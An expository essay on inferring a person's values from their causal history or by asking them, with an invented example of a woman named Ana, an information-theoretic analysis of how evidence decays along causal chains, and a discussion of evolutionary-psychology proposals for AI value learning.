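# Inferring a Person's Values from Their Causal History or by Asking Them

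## What is being inferred, and from what

A person's values are the lasting standards and goals by which that person ranks outcomes and actions. Someone else can find out what they are in two broad ways. One is to reason forward from the person's causal history, which includes natural selection acting on their ancestors, their genes, their upbringing and culture, and the events of their life. The other is to ask the person through surveys, interviews or longer dialogues, which researchers call direct elicitation. Psychologists, geneticists and biographers have long used one or the other. Comparing the two has become a practical matter in artificial intelligence because people want to build systems that act on human values, which first requires identifying those values.

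### Why an AI system would need to know

For a narrow task, a designer can write the goal down. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) gives the usual reason that this stops working for broader tasks, which is that people cannot foresee or specify every situation in which the system will have to act. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, illustrate the problem with a household robot that cooks. The robot correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, has no information about what the animal means to the family, and serves it for dinner. Its designers never thought to specify that it shouldn't cook pets. A rule would have been hard to write anyway, because the line between animals people love and animals people eat is far from obvious, and on a farm the same animal can be both.

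In value learning, a system learns what people value instead of receiving a fixed goal. Sarma and Hay take three principles for it from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them by observing people's choices. The best-known technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes behaviour, assumes that it serves some goal well, and infers a numerical reward function that would explain it. The algorithm still has to start with rough assumptions about the values it is trying to learn. With better assumptions it needs fewer examples, so a system already acting in the world would make fewer harmful mistakes while it learns. Causal history could contribute to value learning mainly by improving these starting assumptions.

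Researchers are often vague about what the system should learn. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. Their sample favours that result because they drew it from papers citing four well-known works, most of which are about training models on human feedback, a method that relies on preferences between answers. Their annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The gap is large even after a generous allowance for both limitations, and it affects how models are trained. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions, human raters considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the training then reduced their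 judgements to a single reward signal. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that this treats a deep moral commitment and a surface preference alike.

### What counts as a value

Psychologists have a fairly stable working definition of values. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) instead follows the philosopher Charles Taylor and defines values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with a close friend wants a place that is open and allows some intimacy. Intimacy counts as a value because the person cares about it, while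 being open is just a condition for getting dinner.

The definitions disagree less about context than they seem to. Schwartz and Bardi require goals that carry over from one situation to the next, while Klingefjord and colleagues stress that people develop special values for contexts such as parenting or medicine. But a standard can apply only in certain contexts and still be the same standard each time one of them recurs. Both definitions exclude anything that lasts only as long as one mood or one decision.

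An invented example helps distinguish the related notions. Ana has been offered a job she has wanted for years, in a city four hours away. Her father is 81, lives alone ten minutes from her flat and is getting frailer. She cannot take the job and stay near him.

A desire can pass quickly. Ana longs to leave her job after a dull Monday, but by Wednesday the longing has gone. Values also involve strong feeling, and the European Social Survey (2023) describes people who value independence as despairing when they are helpless to protect it. But values persist when the feeling is absent, and people use them to judge their own desires. Values can also be hard to tell from habits. Ana phones her father every evening, which may express how much he matters to her or may be a habit she no longer has a reason for. A log of the calls would look the same in both cases. One rough test is whether she would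 mind discovering that she had stopped.

Whether a daughter ought to stay with a frail father is an ethical question, whereas what Ana ranks higher is a fact about Ana. The two are easily confused because philosophers also use "values" for moral facts. Klingefjord and colleagues, for example, quote Iason Gabriel's definition of values as facts about what is good or bad. The essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, which proposes to use that field to define human values, explicitly separates the two and makes only empirical claims about what moral intuitions humans have.

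A single choice is also weaker evidence of a value than it seems. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example with two routes for a car trip. They score each route for efficiency (time, as a negative number) and for sustainability (fuel, likewise). The city route scores −1.8 and −2.0, the highway −2.1 and −1.2. Take a driver for whom efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability:

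- City route: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6
- Highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver takes the highway, which is slower and burns less fuel. An observer who inferred the driver's top priority from that one trip would conclude that it was sustainability, when it is efficiency. With these scores, the choice shows only that the driver weights efficiency less than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability. Even the meaning of "twice as important" depends on the units used to measure time and fuel, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn.

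### Values nearly everyone has, and one person's priorities

Shared human values are evaluative tendencies that nearly all people have, and the standard example is care for one's children. Individual priorities are the weights a person gives to conflicting values. Writers on value learning often switch between the two without saying so, and it matters which one a method is meant to recover. Almost anyone could guess, without investigating Ana, that she cares about her father and wants to do well in her work. The open question is how much each matters to her when she has to choose between them.

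Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues formalize a related division. Their grounding function scores how far each option serves each value, and they assume that everyone in the domain roughly agrees on those scores. An agent's value system is its ranking of the options, which follows from the weights it gives those values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) extends the scheme to whole societies by clustering people whose priorities are similar. In both papers, people agree on what the values mean but can still prioritize them differently. For example, two drivers can agree about which route uses less fuel even if one of them does not care about saving fuel.

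Survey data show a common pattern in people's values and a wide spread around it. Schwartz and Bardi compared ratings of ten types of value in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, then checked the pattern against schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54. Benevolence ranked highest, followed closely by self-direction and universalism, and power ranked last. In 83% of the samples, the average ranking correlated at least 0.80 with the worldwide one. But these correlations are between group averages, and averaging over a few hundred people hides the individual differences that would decide a case like Ana's. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on 82 countries, reports that individuals differ substantially even though the averages are similar. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) found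 more consensus than disagreement across countries in three large data sets. *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* summarises their result as showing that values vary much more within countries than between them.

Family care, the motive closest to Ana's problem, follows the same pattern. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reports responses from 15,915 people to statements such as "Caring for family members is important to me". In the 2016 to 2019 wave, the average for family care was 5.33 in Brazil, 5.48 in Germany and 5.90 in China. The standard deviations within those countries were between 1.03 and 1.28, roughly twice the largest gap between the averages. The participants were a convenience sample with an average age of 24, so few of them can have had an 81-year-old father, and the averages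 are poor evidence about each country as a whole. Even so, answers varied widely within each country. A method could correctly infer the shared motive in every country and still be nearly useless for telling one Brazilian from another.

### The causal chain

Everything that either route can use as evidence has a place in one sequence of causes:

*selection on ancestors → genome → development and experience → present state of mind → answers and actions*

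Selection among Ana's ancestors affected which genetic variants she could inherit. Her genome, family, language, culture and experiences all influenced how she developed. That development produced her present state of mind, which contains her values along with her beliefs, memories and moods. In a given situation, that state of mind produces what she says and does.

Her history therefore helped shape her values, which in turn influence her answers. Someone working from her history reasons from causes to a likely effect, and goes wrong when causes they didn't know about also shaped her values. Someone working from her answers reasons from an effect back to a cause. This is difficult because her values are never the only cause of an answer. The wording of the question also affects it, as does a wish to look like a good daughter or a mistaken idea of what the new job involves.

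The chain is a simplification. Culture has its own history and passes between people without going through the genome. Actions also shape later experience. If Ana takes the job, her years in the new city become part of what formed her, and she may come to rank things differently. So the chain describes a person at a particular time, and an estimate of her values made before the move may be out of date a few years after it.

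Four people with different evidence could each say something about what Ana would put first.

A biologist would begin with what humans share with other mammals. Sarma and Hay summarise work by Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven on emotional systems in the mammalian brain. These include a system for care, directed at loved ones and above all at offspring, and one for panic and grief, which separation from caregivers activates in young animals. The biologist could therefore predict that leaving her father will hurt Ana, but would predict the same for her neighbour. The prediction is also a little stretched, because Sarma and Hay describe both systems as centred on parents and their young, and Ana is an adult with a parent who needs looking after.

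A geneticist with her DNA could compute polygenic scores, each of which predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many variants. Each score would estimate the average for people with genomes like hers on a trait that researchers have measured. None of those traits is "puts her father before her career", so linking a measured trait to that value would take a further, less reliable step.

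The biographer knows particular events, such as Ana giving up a place at a distant university at nineteen to nurse her dying mother. Ana may have come away from this putting family first, or she may have resolved never to make that sacrifice again. The event alone fits both equally well.

An interviewer can ask Ana and follow up on her answers. The interviewer may learn that by "staying" she means her father not being alone, and that she has never talked with him about moving too. None of the other three could easily have learned that. But Ana may not have made up her mind, or she may give the answer she can bear to say aloud.

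### Two research programmes

*Mammalian Value Systems* tries to infer human values from the early part of their causal history. Sarma and Hay propose that human values break down, informally, into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They would give an AI system the mammalian values as its initial assumption. These consist of the seven systems that Panksepp and Biven describe (seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play), which are rooted largely in older parts of the brain beneath the cortex. Artificial cognition would take the place of human cognition. For the cultural component, they imagine the system analysing humanity's digitised literature, cinema and online communication, and gradually refining its model of what people value. They state explicitly that mammalian values are not the same as human values.

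This approach is a hybrid from the outset, with history supplying the starting point and observation supplying the rest. It is also only a sketch. Sarma and Hay give no procedure for deciding how much of a given value belongs to which component, and they acknowledge leaving out the controversies in the neuroscience they rely on. They suggest that many conflicts of value are really conflicts of position. For example, one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, but underneath one wants spice and the other noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits them both. Some disputes between people, and perhaps between cultures, may be resolved this way. Ana's conflict will be resolved this way only if some arrangement serves both of the things she cares about. Otherwise, a starting assumption that includes attachment and ambition does not determine which matters more to her. Part of what might determine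 this, such as what the people around her expect of a daughter, falls under cultural history, and Sarma and Hay allow that an AI system might not come to reproduce all of that component.

Klingefjord and colleagues infer values from their effects. A language model interviews people about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to while making them. If someone opens with a slogan, the model still asks about their own life. Ana's interview might start from the year she gave up university. The result is a "values card", a short description of what the person attends to in that kind of situation, in terms the person can recognise and correct. The cards don't include weights, so participants order the values by judging which of two is wiser in a given context. These judgements can differ from the priorities a person acts on. Ana might think it wiser to stay and still take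 the job.

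## How information is lost between a cause and a present value

The biologist, the geneticist, the biographer and the interviewer all have evidence about what Ana values most, but it is hard to compare a genome with a conversation. Information theory provides a common unit for measuring how much each reveals. It also shows that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn about her present values from something that helped cause them, and that this limit usually gets lower with each causal step between the two.

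### Mutual information

Mutual information is the amount that someone learns, on average, about one variable by observing another. For two variables X and Y that each have a finite number of possible states, the formula is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X is in state x while Y is in state y, and p(x) and p(y) are the separate probabilities of those states. If X and Y are independent, the fraction always equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so observing one variable gives no information about the other. Base-2 logarithms give the information in bits. If Ana is equally likely to put her father or her career first, evidence that establishes which she puts first provides one bit.

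Swapping X and Y leaves the formula unchanged, so I(X;Y) = I(Y;X). This symmetry is useful because much of the relevant mathematics comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers infer facts about ancestors from living organisms. In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (2014), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel studied how much one can learn about a lineage's past from its present state. Any upper limit they derive on that information also applies to predicting the present from the past.

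The two tasks can still differ in difficulty. *Inferring ancestral sequences in taxon-rich phylogenies* (2010) repeats Sober's older point that the best estimate of a two-state system's earlier state is always its present state, whereas the best estimate of a later state depends on the rates of change, which may be unknown. The biographer is estimating a later state, so knowing that Ana nursed her dying mother helps only if the biographer also has some idea how often people put family first after such an experience.

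How much we learn about something from an observation is also different from how much we know about it afterwards. Sober and Barrett (1992), in *Conjunctive forks and temporally asymmetric inference*, define the total information someone has about something after an observation as the information they had before plus the mutual information between it and the observation. Their example compares what a person ate at age ten with whether they will be dead by ninety. We may learn something about the diet from medical records and almost nothing about the death, yet still be surer of the death. Likewise, evidence that Ana cares about her father can't provide many bits of information, because hardly anyone would have doubted that she does.

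### Screening off and the two theorems

An intermediate cause screens off an earlier one if learning about the earlier cause does not change the probability of the effect for someone who already knows the intermediate one. Suppose Ana's grandmother influenced Ana's values only through the way Ana's mother raised her. Someone who knows exactly how the mother raised Ana cannot predict Ana's values any better by learning about the grandmother.

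The data processing inequality applies to any chain in which a distant cause D affects a nearer cause P, P affects an effect E, and P screens off D from E. In such a chain,

$$I(D;E) \le I(P;E) \quad\text{and}\quad I(D;E) \le I(D;P)$$

The distant cause therefore carries no more information about the effect than the nearer cause does, and the whole chain transmits no more information than its weakest link. When the variables have discrete states, some information is lost unless P is perfectly correlated with one of its neighbours or independent of it. The two links can be different kinds of process, so the inequality can cover a chain from natural selection through a genome to a mind.

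A second result concerns what happens over long periods. In a 2013 draft of the same paper, Sober and Steel present it as the Markov chain convergence theorem. It concerns one system that moves among a finite number of states in discrete steps, under four conditions:

- The probabilities of moving from one state to another stay constant.
- The system can eventually get from any state to any other (irreducibility).
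- The system does not cycle through its states on a fixed schedule. It is enough that it can always stay where it is for one step (aperiodicity).
- The state at any time screens off everything earlier from everything later (the Markov property).

Under these conditions, the mutual information between past and present approaches zero as the time between them grows without limit. The published version drops the requirement of constant probabilities, keeps the Markov property, and adds regularity, which means that within some fixed number of steps the system can get from any state to any state with at least some minimum positive probability. The mutual information then has an exponentially falling upper bound of Ce^(−ct), where t is the elapsed time and C and c are positive constants.

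Both results are mathematical truths, but whether a real process meets their conditions is an empirical question. The convergence theorem suits a population that changes over many generations. The data processing inequality is more relevant to Ana, because her causal history runs through different kinds of things, but it applies only where a later stage really screens off the earlier ones. Her genome, for example, doesn't fully screen off her ancestors, because they also handed down a language and family customs.

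### Counting the bits in Ana's case

Suppose Ana's two possible priorities are equally likely and each link in the chain passes the state on correctly 90% of the time. A cause two links back then matches her priority if both links work or both fail. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Evidence that is right with probability p carries 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information. For comparison, suppose one answer from Ana is right 80% of the time.

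| Evidence | Matches her priority | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Cause one link back | 90% | 0.53 |
| Cause two links back | 82% | 0.32 |
| One answer from Ana | 80% | 0.28 |
| Cause three links back | 75.6% | 0.20 |
| Cause four links back | 70.5% | 0.12 |

Further back, each extra link leaves a little under two thirds of the remaining information. A cause ten links back carries about 0.008 bits and matches her priority 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

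These accuracies are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If each link were right 99% of the time, a cause three links back would carry 0.81 bits, well above what the answer carries. So how informative a cause is depends at least as much on the accuracy of the links as on the number of links or years.

The answer and the three-link cause together carry about 0.41 bits if their errors are independent. This is less than the sum of what they carry separately, 0.48 bits, because some of their information overlaps. They agree about 65% of the time, and when they do, they are right 93% of the time. When they disagree, the answer is still the better guess, but it is right only 56% of the time. Since the best guess is always Ana's answer, someone with both kinds of evidence guesses right 80% of the time, the same as someone with only the answer. But the cause helps them judge when to trust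 the answer, which would be useful to an interviewer deciding whether to ask again.

### Three ways of losing information

Different causes can have the same effect. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of upbringing, two of which always lead people to put family first and two of which always lead them to put their careers first. Someone who knows Ana's upbringing can predict her priority perfectly, but someone who knows only her priority can only narrow the four upbringings down to two. The mutual information between upbringing and priority is one bit, which is all of the uncertainty about her priority but only half of the two bits of uncertainty about her upbringing. Convergence of this kind therefore doesn't make it harder to predict values from history.

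An interviewer has to infer Ana's values from her answers, which is difficult because different values can lead to the same answer. Ana may say that she would stay because she puts her father first, or because she puts her career first and is ashamed of it.

Because of chance, two people with identical histories might still end up ranking things differently. If so, even someone who knew a person's whole history would sometimes be wrong about what that person values.

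Unrecorded inputs look like chance in the data. Suppose that people who give up a university place to nurse a parent put family first afterwards if the parent was grateful, but swear never to do it again if the parent was resentful, and that the two reactions are equally common. A biographer who has recorded only the sacrifice has zero bits of information about the resulting priority and could easily conclude that such events have random effects. Recording the parent's reaction as well would provide the full bit. Better records can recover information lost this way, but they can't remove real chance. A figure such as 90% for a link combines the two and doesn't show how much each contributes.

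### Drift and selection in the Moran model

Some evolutionary processes destroy information faster than others. Sober and Steel compare five of them in the Moran model, a simple description of a population of fixed size N. Each individual has trait A or B. At each step, one individual copies itself and one dies. If both are picked at random, the population changes by drift. Under selection, individuals with one trait are more likely to reproduce or survive than those with the other.

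Suppose everyone in the population now has trait A. Sober and Steel ask how strongly this favours the hypothesis that A was common at some past time over the hypothesis that it was rare. They measure this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if A was common divided by its probability if A was rare. They cite a convention under which a ratio of 8 separates weak from strong evidence. The favoured hypothesis can still be improbable when the ratio is high, because its probability also depends on how probable it was before the observation.

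They first assume unlimited time and no mutation, so one trait always takes over eventually. Under drift, a trait with x copies in a population of N takes over with probability x/N. If selection favours one trait by a constant amount, trait A takes over with probability (1 − cˣ)/(1 − cᴺ), where c is the fitness of B divided by the fitness of A. The table applies their formulas to a population of ten that was equally likely to start with one or nine copies of A. Where selection favours A or B by a constant amount, the favoured trait is twice as fit.

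| Process | A takes over from 1 copy | A takes over from 9 copies | Likelihood ratio | Bits shared by start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for A | 0.50 | 0.999 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Drift | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.53 |
| Selection for B | 0.001 | 0.50 | 511 | 0.31 |
| Selection for the rarer trait | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.3 | 0.01 |
| Selection for the commoner trait | 0.002 | 0.998 | 511 | 0.98 |

Sober and Steel prove the order of the first three ratios in general. If selection favours A, A can take over from almost any starting frequency, so its success is weak evidence of how common it was at first, but if selection works against A, it has hardly any chance of taking over unless it was already common. They connect this to Darwin's remark that adaptive characters are almost useless for classifying species. Whales and fish both have fins because fins are good for swimming, so the resemblance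 is poor evidence of common ancestry.

Selection for whichever trait is more common preserves more evidence about the starting state than drift does, and selection for whichever trait is rarer preserves less. Sober and Steel do not rank all five processes, because some comparisons depend on the strength of selection. The two ratios of 511 are equal only because of the numbers chosen here.

In the last two columns of the table, selection for B gives a far higher ratio than drift but fewer bits. The ratio describes one observation, that A has taken over. Under selection for B, this is very strong evidence about the start, but it happens only about a quarter of the time. Mutual information averages over both possible endings, and the average is low because the other ending, in which B takes over, reveals little about the start. Sober and Steel use the ratio because they have a single observation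 to explain.

The ratios keep the same order in the more realistic case of finite time and some mutation, provided the time is long enough and mutation is rare enough for that length of time. Mutation also stops the population from getting stuck with one trait, so information about its past declines towards zero under all five processes, though at different speeds.

### When selection makes the outcome predictable

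If selection wipes out the traces of where a population started, someone who wants to infer values from evolution might optimistically conclude that the starting point hardly matters and that knowing what selection favoured is enough.

The first row of the table supports this. Someone who knows that selection favours A, but not how the population started, can predict the outcome 75% of the time, compared with 50% under drift. If A is ten times as fit as B, the figure rises to 95%, while the start and the end share only 0.05 bits of information.

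Losing information about the starting point does not by itself make the outcome predictable. Selection that favours the rarer trait destroys nearly all of that information, yet either trait is equally likely to take over eventually. When selection favours the more common trait, knowing the selection pressure is useless for predicting the outcome without also knowing the starting point. Strong selection in one constant direction both erases information about the starting point and makes the outcome predictable.

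A related mathematical result has a similar condition. *Relative entropy in biological systems* (2015) studies the replicator equation, in which strategies that do better than average become more common. If one strategy is dominant, meaning roughly that it does at least as well as the others whatever the rest of the population does, the information that the population "has left to learn" never increases. Neither trait is dominant when the advantage goes to whichever trait is rarer, or to whichever is more common.

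Experiments with living populations show that selection can quickly erase differences left by history, but that chance can slow the process. Fragata, Simões and colleagues (2014), in *Laboratory Selection Quickly Erases Historical Differentiation*, collected fruit flies from populations in Portugal, France and the Netherlands whose chromosomes differed markedly, and bred them under identical laboratory conditions for 22 generations. At generation 6 the Dutch flies were larger, laid more eggs and survived starvation longer. The differences in starvation resistance were no longer significant by generation 11, nor were those in fertility by generation 14. The populations converged at different rates and by different routes. The team tested only 15 to 24 pairs per population each time, so they could have missed small differences, but the convergence is clear. In earlier work with flies from neighbouring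 Portuguese sites, the same team often found that chance slowed convergence, probably because of drift in the first laboratory generations.

Evolving microbes can retain traces of their history. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, adaptation accounted for most of the change in fitness, but the strains' histories still had a significant influence. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that the viruses' histories left traces in their genes but not in their observable traits, so a trace that has vanished from one characteristic may survive in another.

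For human values, the optimistic inference is most plausible where the selection pressure was strong, constant and known. The fly experimenters chose the conditions, but nobody recorded the pressures on Ana's ancestors. A trait that selection made universal would also not help distinguish Ana's priorities from anyone else's.

### Where the limits do not apply

All these losses depend on what the observer knows. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect, now usually called Laplace's demon, that knew every force and the position of every object at one moment and could calculate the whole past and future from them. Sober and Steel point out that the demon could recover the past only if the laws were one-to-one as well as deterministic, because otherwise different pasts could lead to exactly the same present.

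Prediction from the past is less demanding. Under deterministic laws, Laplace's demon, with a complete record of everything that affected Ana and the ability to work out the consequences, would lose no information, however many steps lay in between. In practice, that record would have to include details such as her mother's mood on a particular afternoon. Information is therefore lost through gaps in the record and whatever real chance there is, not through distance alone.

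A biographer can rarely observe even one past event directly and usually has only a trace of it, such as a letter Ana wrote in the year her mother died. Sober and Barrett show that if an event screens off its trace from its other effects, the trace carries at least as much information about the event as about those effects. The letter is therefore likely to be better evidence of what happened that year than of what Ana wants now. If the event is one link from her priority and the letter describes it correctly 90% of the time, the letter gives the biographer 0.32 bits about her priority, compared with 0.53 bits from knowing the event itself. A second letter, or a friend's recollection, would recover some of the lost information.

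Several lines of evidence can also make up for a cause's age. The data processing inequality compares causes along a single chain, but evolution branches. Sober and Steel describe an ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants, only two of which also descend from a more recent ancestor. Together, the hundred may reveal more about the ancient ancestor than about the recent one. When a trait has five or more possible states, independent witnesses are not always better than witnesses who influenced each other, contrary to intuition.

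According to *How much can evolved characters tell us about the tree that generated them?*, even with many descendants to compare, one generally can't expect to recover the ancestor's state with near certainty, because it may have changed on the branches right next to the ancestor, before most of the branching took place. In *Predicting the ancestral character changes in a tree is typically easier*, Gascuel and Steel (2013) note from earlier theoretical work that reconstructing that state isn't feasible if mutation is too fast.

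Researchers could know more about the ancient pressure that shaped parental care in early mammals than about the last months of Ana's mother's life. Billions of living descendants carry evidence of that pressure, while Ana and her father may be the only living witnesses to those months. Knowing more about the pressure wouldn't mean researchers could predict Ana's choice from it, because even perfect knowledge of a distant cause provides only as many bits about her priority as the causal chain between them transmits.

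Her answers are limited in a similar way, because her values are not their only cause. The 80% figure was an assumption, and if her answer were right only 60% of the time, it would carry about 0.03 bits, roughly a quarter of what the cause four links back carries in the example.

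## From evolutionary pressures to values that humans share

Natural selection is a poor guide to how Ana differs from other people, but it could be a much better one to what she shares with them.

### A definition of human values based on evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* makes the most ambitious case for deriving shared values from evolution. Evolutionary psychology studies minds and behaviour as products of natural selection. The essay proposes telling an AI system engaged in value learning that "human values" refers to whatever adaptations humans have concerning which outcomes they prefer. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its owners, or their relatives, to leave more descendants.

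The argument starts from the premise that selection shapes animal behaviour, including social behaviour, just as it shapes bodies. Humans live in groups larger than close family, so selection also shaped their intuitions about how group members should treat each other. The definition therefore covers two kinds of adaptation. Some serve the interests of a person and their kin, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that allow groups to function, such as accepting that almost all of that money belongs to other people. The definition also covers simple preferences, like enjoying flowers, parks and temperatures around 75°F (24°C).

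The next premise is that evolutionary theory can predict these adaptations and explain why humans have them. The author thinks this could work even for values that depend on circumstances. Suppose people who grew up in a society that seemed to be in danger consistently gave more weight to social cohesion. That tendency might be an adaptation, in which case the definition would include the whole conditional rule. Fear of snakes may work similarly. The author suggests that humans have an inborn ability to recognise snakes and quickly learn from the people around them which species to fear.

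Finally, the theory is supposed to explain when values stop being adaptive. Human adaptations suit the lives of Stone Age hunter-gatherers in Africa better than later ways of life, because societies have changed much faster than genes. Evolutionary psychologists call this "mismatch". A love of sugar and fat, for example, now contributes to diabetes and heart attacks.

Much of the field consists of plausible hypotheses that are easier to propose than to test, and the author doesn't claim that it can already identify all human values. Completing the project would mean more or less solving evolutionary psychology, and probably neurology, psychology and perhaps economics as well. For now, the proposal provides only a target and an existing field in which to start looking, though most of the alignment papers reviewed by Smart and colleagues provide less.

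### What a shared ordering leaves open

Even a complete evolutionary psychology would leave many choices undecided. The author says that evolved moral intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes, which ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others. These intuitions clearly rank human survival above extinction, but they don't settle how to weigh individual rights against group cohesion, and societies differ on this. A utility function ranks every outcome by assigning it a number, and many different utility functions agree with the same partial ordering.

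Suppose the only relevant values Ana shares with everyone else are that, other things being equal, it is better if her father has company and better if she has the job. Then having both is the best outcome and having neither is the worst. But these values don't rank the two outcomes she actually has to choose between, so two complete rankings fit. The number of possible rankings grows quickly with more values. If an outcome either serves a value or doesn't, and people agree only that serving an additional value is an improvement, three values allow 48 complete rankings without ties and four allow 1,680,384.

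A commenter on the essay objected that human values conflict, and that opinion is split closer to 50–50 on matters that people cannot pursue individually. The commenter added that a value should at least allow someone to make a decision. The author replied that the definition covers only what the great majority of people share. This reply defends the definition but makes it much less useful, because people mostly need guidance about values when those values conflict. The author also hadn't specified what to do if 2–4% of people turned out to have different genetic variants and therefore different values.

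Another objection was that inferring values from evolution encourages tribalism, because concern for all of humanity is a late and strange development. The author agreed that this was true on the savannah. But in a connected world of eight billion people, some of whom belong to nuclear-armed alliances, the author thinks it is intelligent to treat the whole species and its pets as the tribe. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other right now.

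The commenter's argument is stronger. It may be wise to count more people as members of one's tribe, but the author bases that conclusion on present dangers, not on an adaptation that everyone has. An AI system looking for evolved preferences would also find the preference for one's own group, and would need another reason to disregard it.

Mismatch does not reliably provide that reason. A maladaptive trait is one that now reduces reproduction by its owner or their relatives, which doesn't mean that the owner would want to be rid of it. For sugar, the two standards give roughly the same answer because few people want diabetes. They give different answers for contraception, which lets people satisfy sexual desire without having children. The desire then fails by the standard of reproduction, yet people who use contraception are usually getting what they want. The author concedes that evolutionary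 psychology doesn't really settle what an AI system should do about maladaptive values, and falls back on asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, an idea called coherent extrapolated volition.

### Why a trait evolved and what motivates it

Biologists distinguish between ultimate and proximate explanations of behaviour. An ultimate explanation gives the reason a trait spread among an animal's ancestors, while a proximate one describes the mechanism that produces the behaviour in the living animal. The ultimate explanation of why a mother feeds her baby is that babies whose mothers fed them were more likely to survive and pass on their genes. The proximate explanation might be that she loves him or can't bear to hear him cry. She doesn't need to know or care about genes. Her values are part of the proximate explanation, so someone could know why a behaviour evolved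 without knowing which value motivates it.

A woman in a small band of hunter-gatherers might have cared for her own children because they were hers, or she might have delighted in any creature with a baby's big eyes and round cheeks. If nearly every such creature she held was her own child, either motive would have led her to feed, carry and guard the child, so her behaviour would be no evidence for one motive over the other. Selection acts on motives only through the behaviour they cause, so it would have favoured both about equally.

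The motives lead to different behaviour around pets. A woman with only the first motive will care little about a puppy, whereas a woman with the second will fuss over it and grieve when it dies. Before contraception, a woman with either motive was likely to have children, but now she can choose not to. If she has only the first motive, she may not feel that anything is missing without them, since that motive concerns children she already has. The second would make her want something small to look after, so she might have a baby or get a dog. If the household robot in Sarma and Hay's example had inferred only the first motive from human evolution, it could still have cooked the family pet.

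The two motives probably led to different behaviour in some ancestral situations. Ten-year-olds no longer looked like babies but still needed food, and the neighbours had babies too. The more often such situations arose, the fewer motives would have produced adaptive behaviour in all of them. A complete record of ancestral life would therefore narrow down the possible motives, but it could not distinguish between motives that lead to different behaviour only in situations that did not yet exist. Watching how people treat puppies can distinguish between them, but that evidence comes from the motive's present effects, not its history.

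### Unknown conditions and accidents

Biologists can sometimes predict a structure precisely from its function. *Mysteries of Morality* gives the example of researchers who predicted the microstructure of a water strider's legs. Biologists can also infer a function from a structure. The paper's example is the Achilles tendon, whose material properties show that it is designed for running and not for walking.

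Predicting human values from evolutionary pressures is harder than predicting the legs of an insect that walks on water. The surface of water behaves as it did millions of years ago, so researchers can measure it today, but they can't measure how often ancestral mothers held other people's babies or how ancestral groups punished cheats. They could guess which conditions would have favoured the values people hold now, but that guess couldn't then serve as independent evidence of those values.

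Even someone who knew the selection pressures might not be able to predict the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that human kindness depended on accidents of ancestry. Their main example is empathy. Human ancestors needed to predict what others in their group would do, partly to tell friends from enemies. Because their brains were similar, one easy way to do this was to imagine being the other person. But what people imagine can affect their own feelings, so they wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a guess and expect the real story to be more complicated.

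They also suggest that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general kindness because these feelings evolved before humans were clever enough to solve the same problems by explicit reasoning. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might have evolved an exact sense of kinship instead, distinguishing a relative who shared 50% of their ancestry from one who shared 12.5%. They could have formed alliances without ever feeling kinship with strangers. If this is right, predicting human kindness would have required knowing what human brains were like at the time, as well as knowing that human ancestors benefited from having allies.

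On this account of empathy, wincing at a stranger's pain would be a by-product of an ability that spread for another reason. The evolutionary definition of human values, if it includes only adaptations, would therefore exclude something that many people consider central to those values. Elsewhere, *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* refers more broadly to the evolved machinery underlying moral intuitions, which could include by-products. But predicting those would require knowing how the machinery works as well as why it evolved.

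Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that one reason slavery mostly ended was the Christian belief that God made all human beings, who therefore have equal status in the eyes of Heaven. They suggest that this belief also helped Christianity spread by motivating missionaries to convert distant peoples. Anyone trying to predict modern values from life on the savannah would have had to foresee which ideas would spread and how societies would respond to them. The role of culture is hard to test because there has been only one human history, but it would explain why evolution alone is such a weak answer to the objection about tribalism.

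Yudkowsky and Soares mainly warn that AI systems will not become kind by default. The accidents of evolution are less of an obstacle to learning existing people's values, because researchers can study the results in living people.

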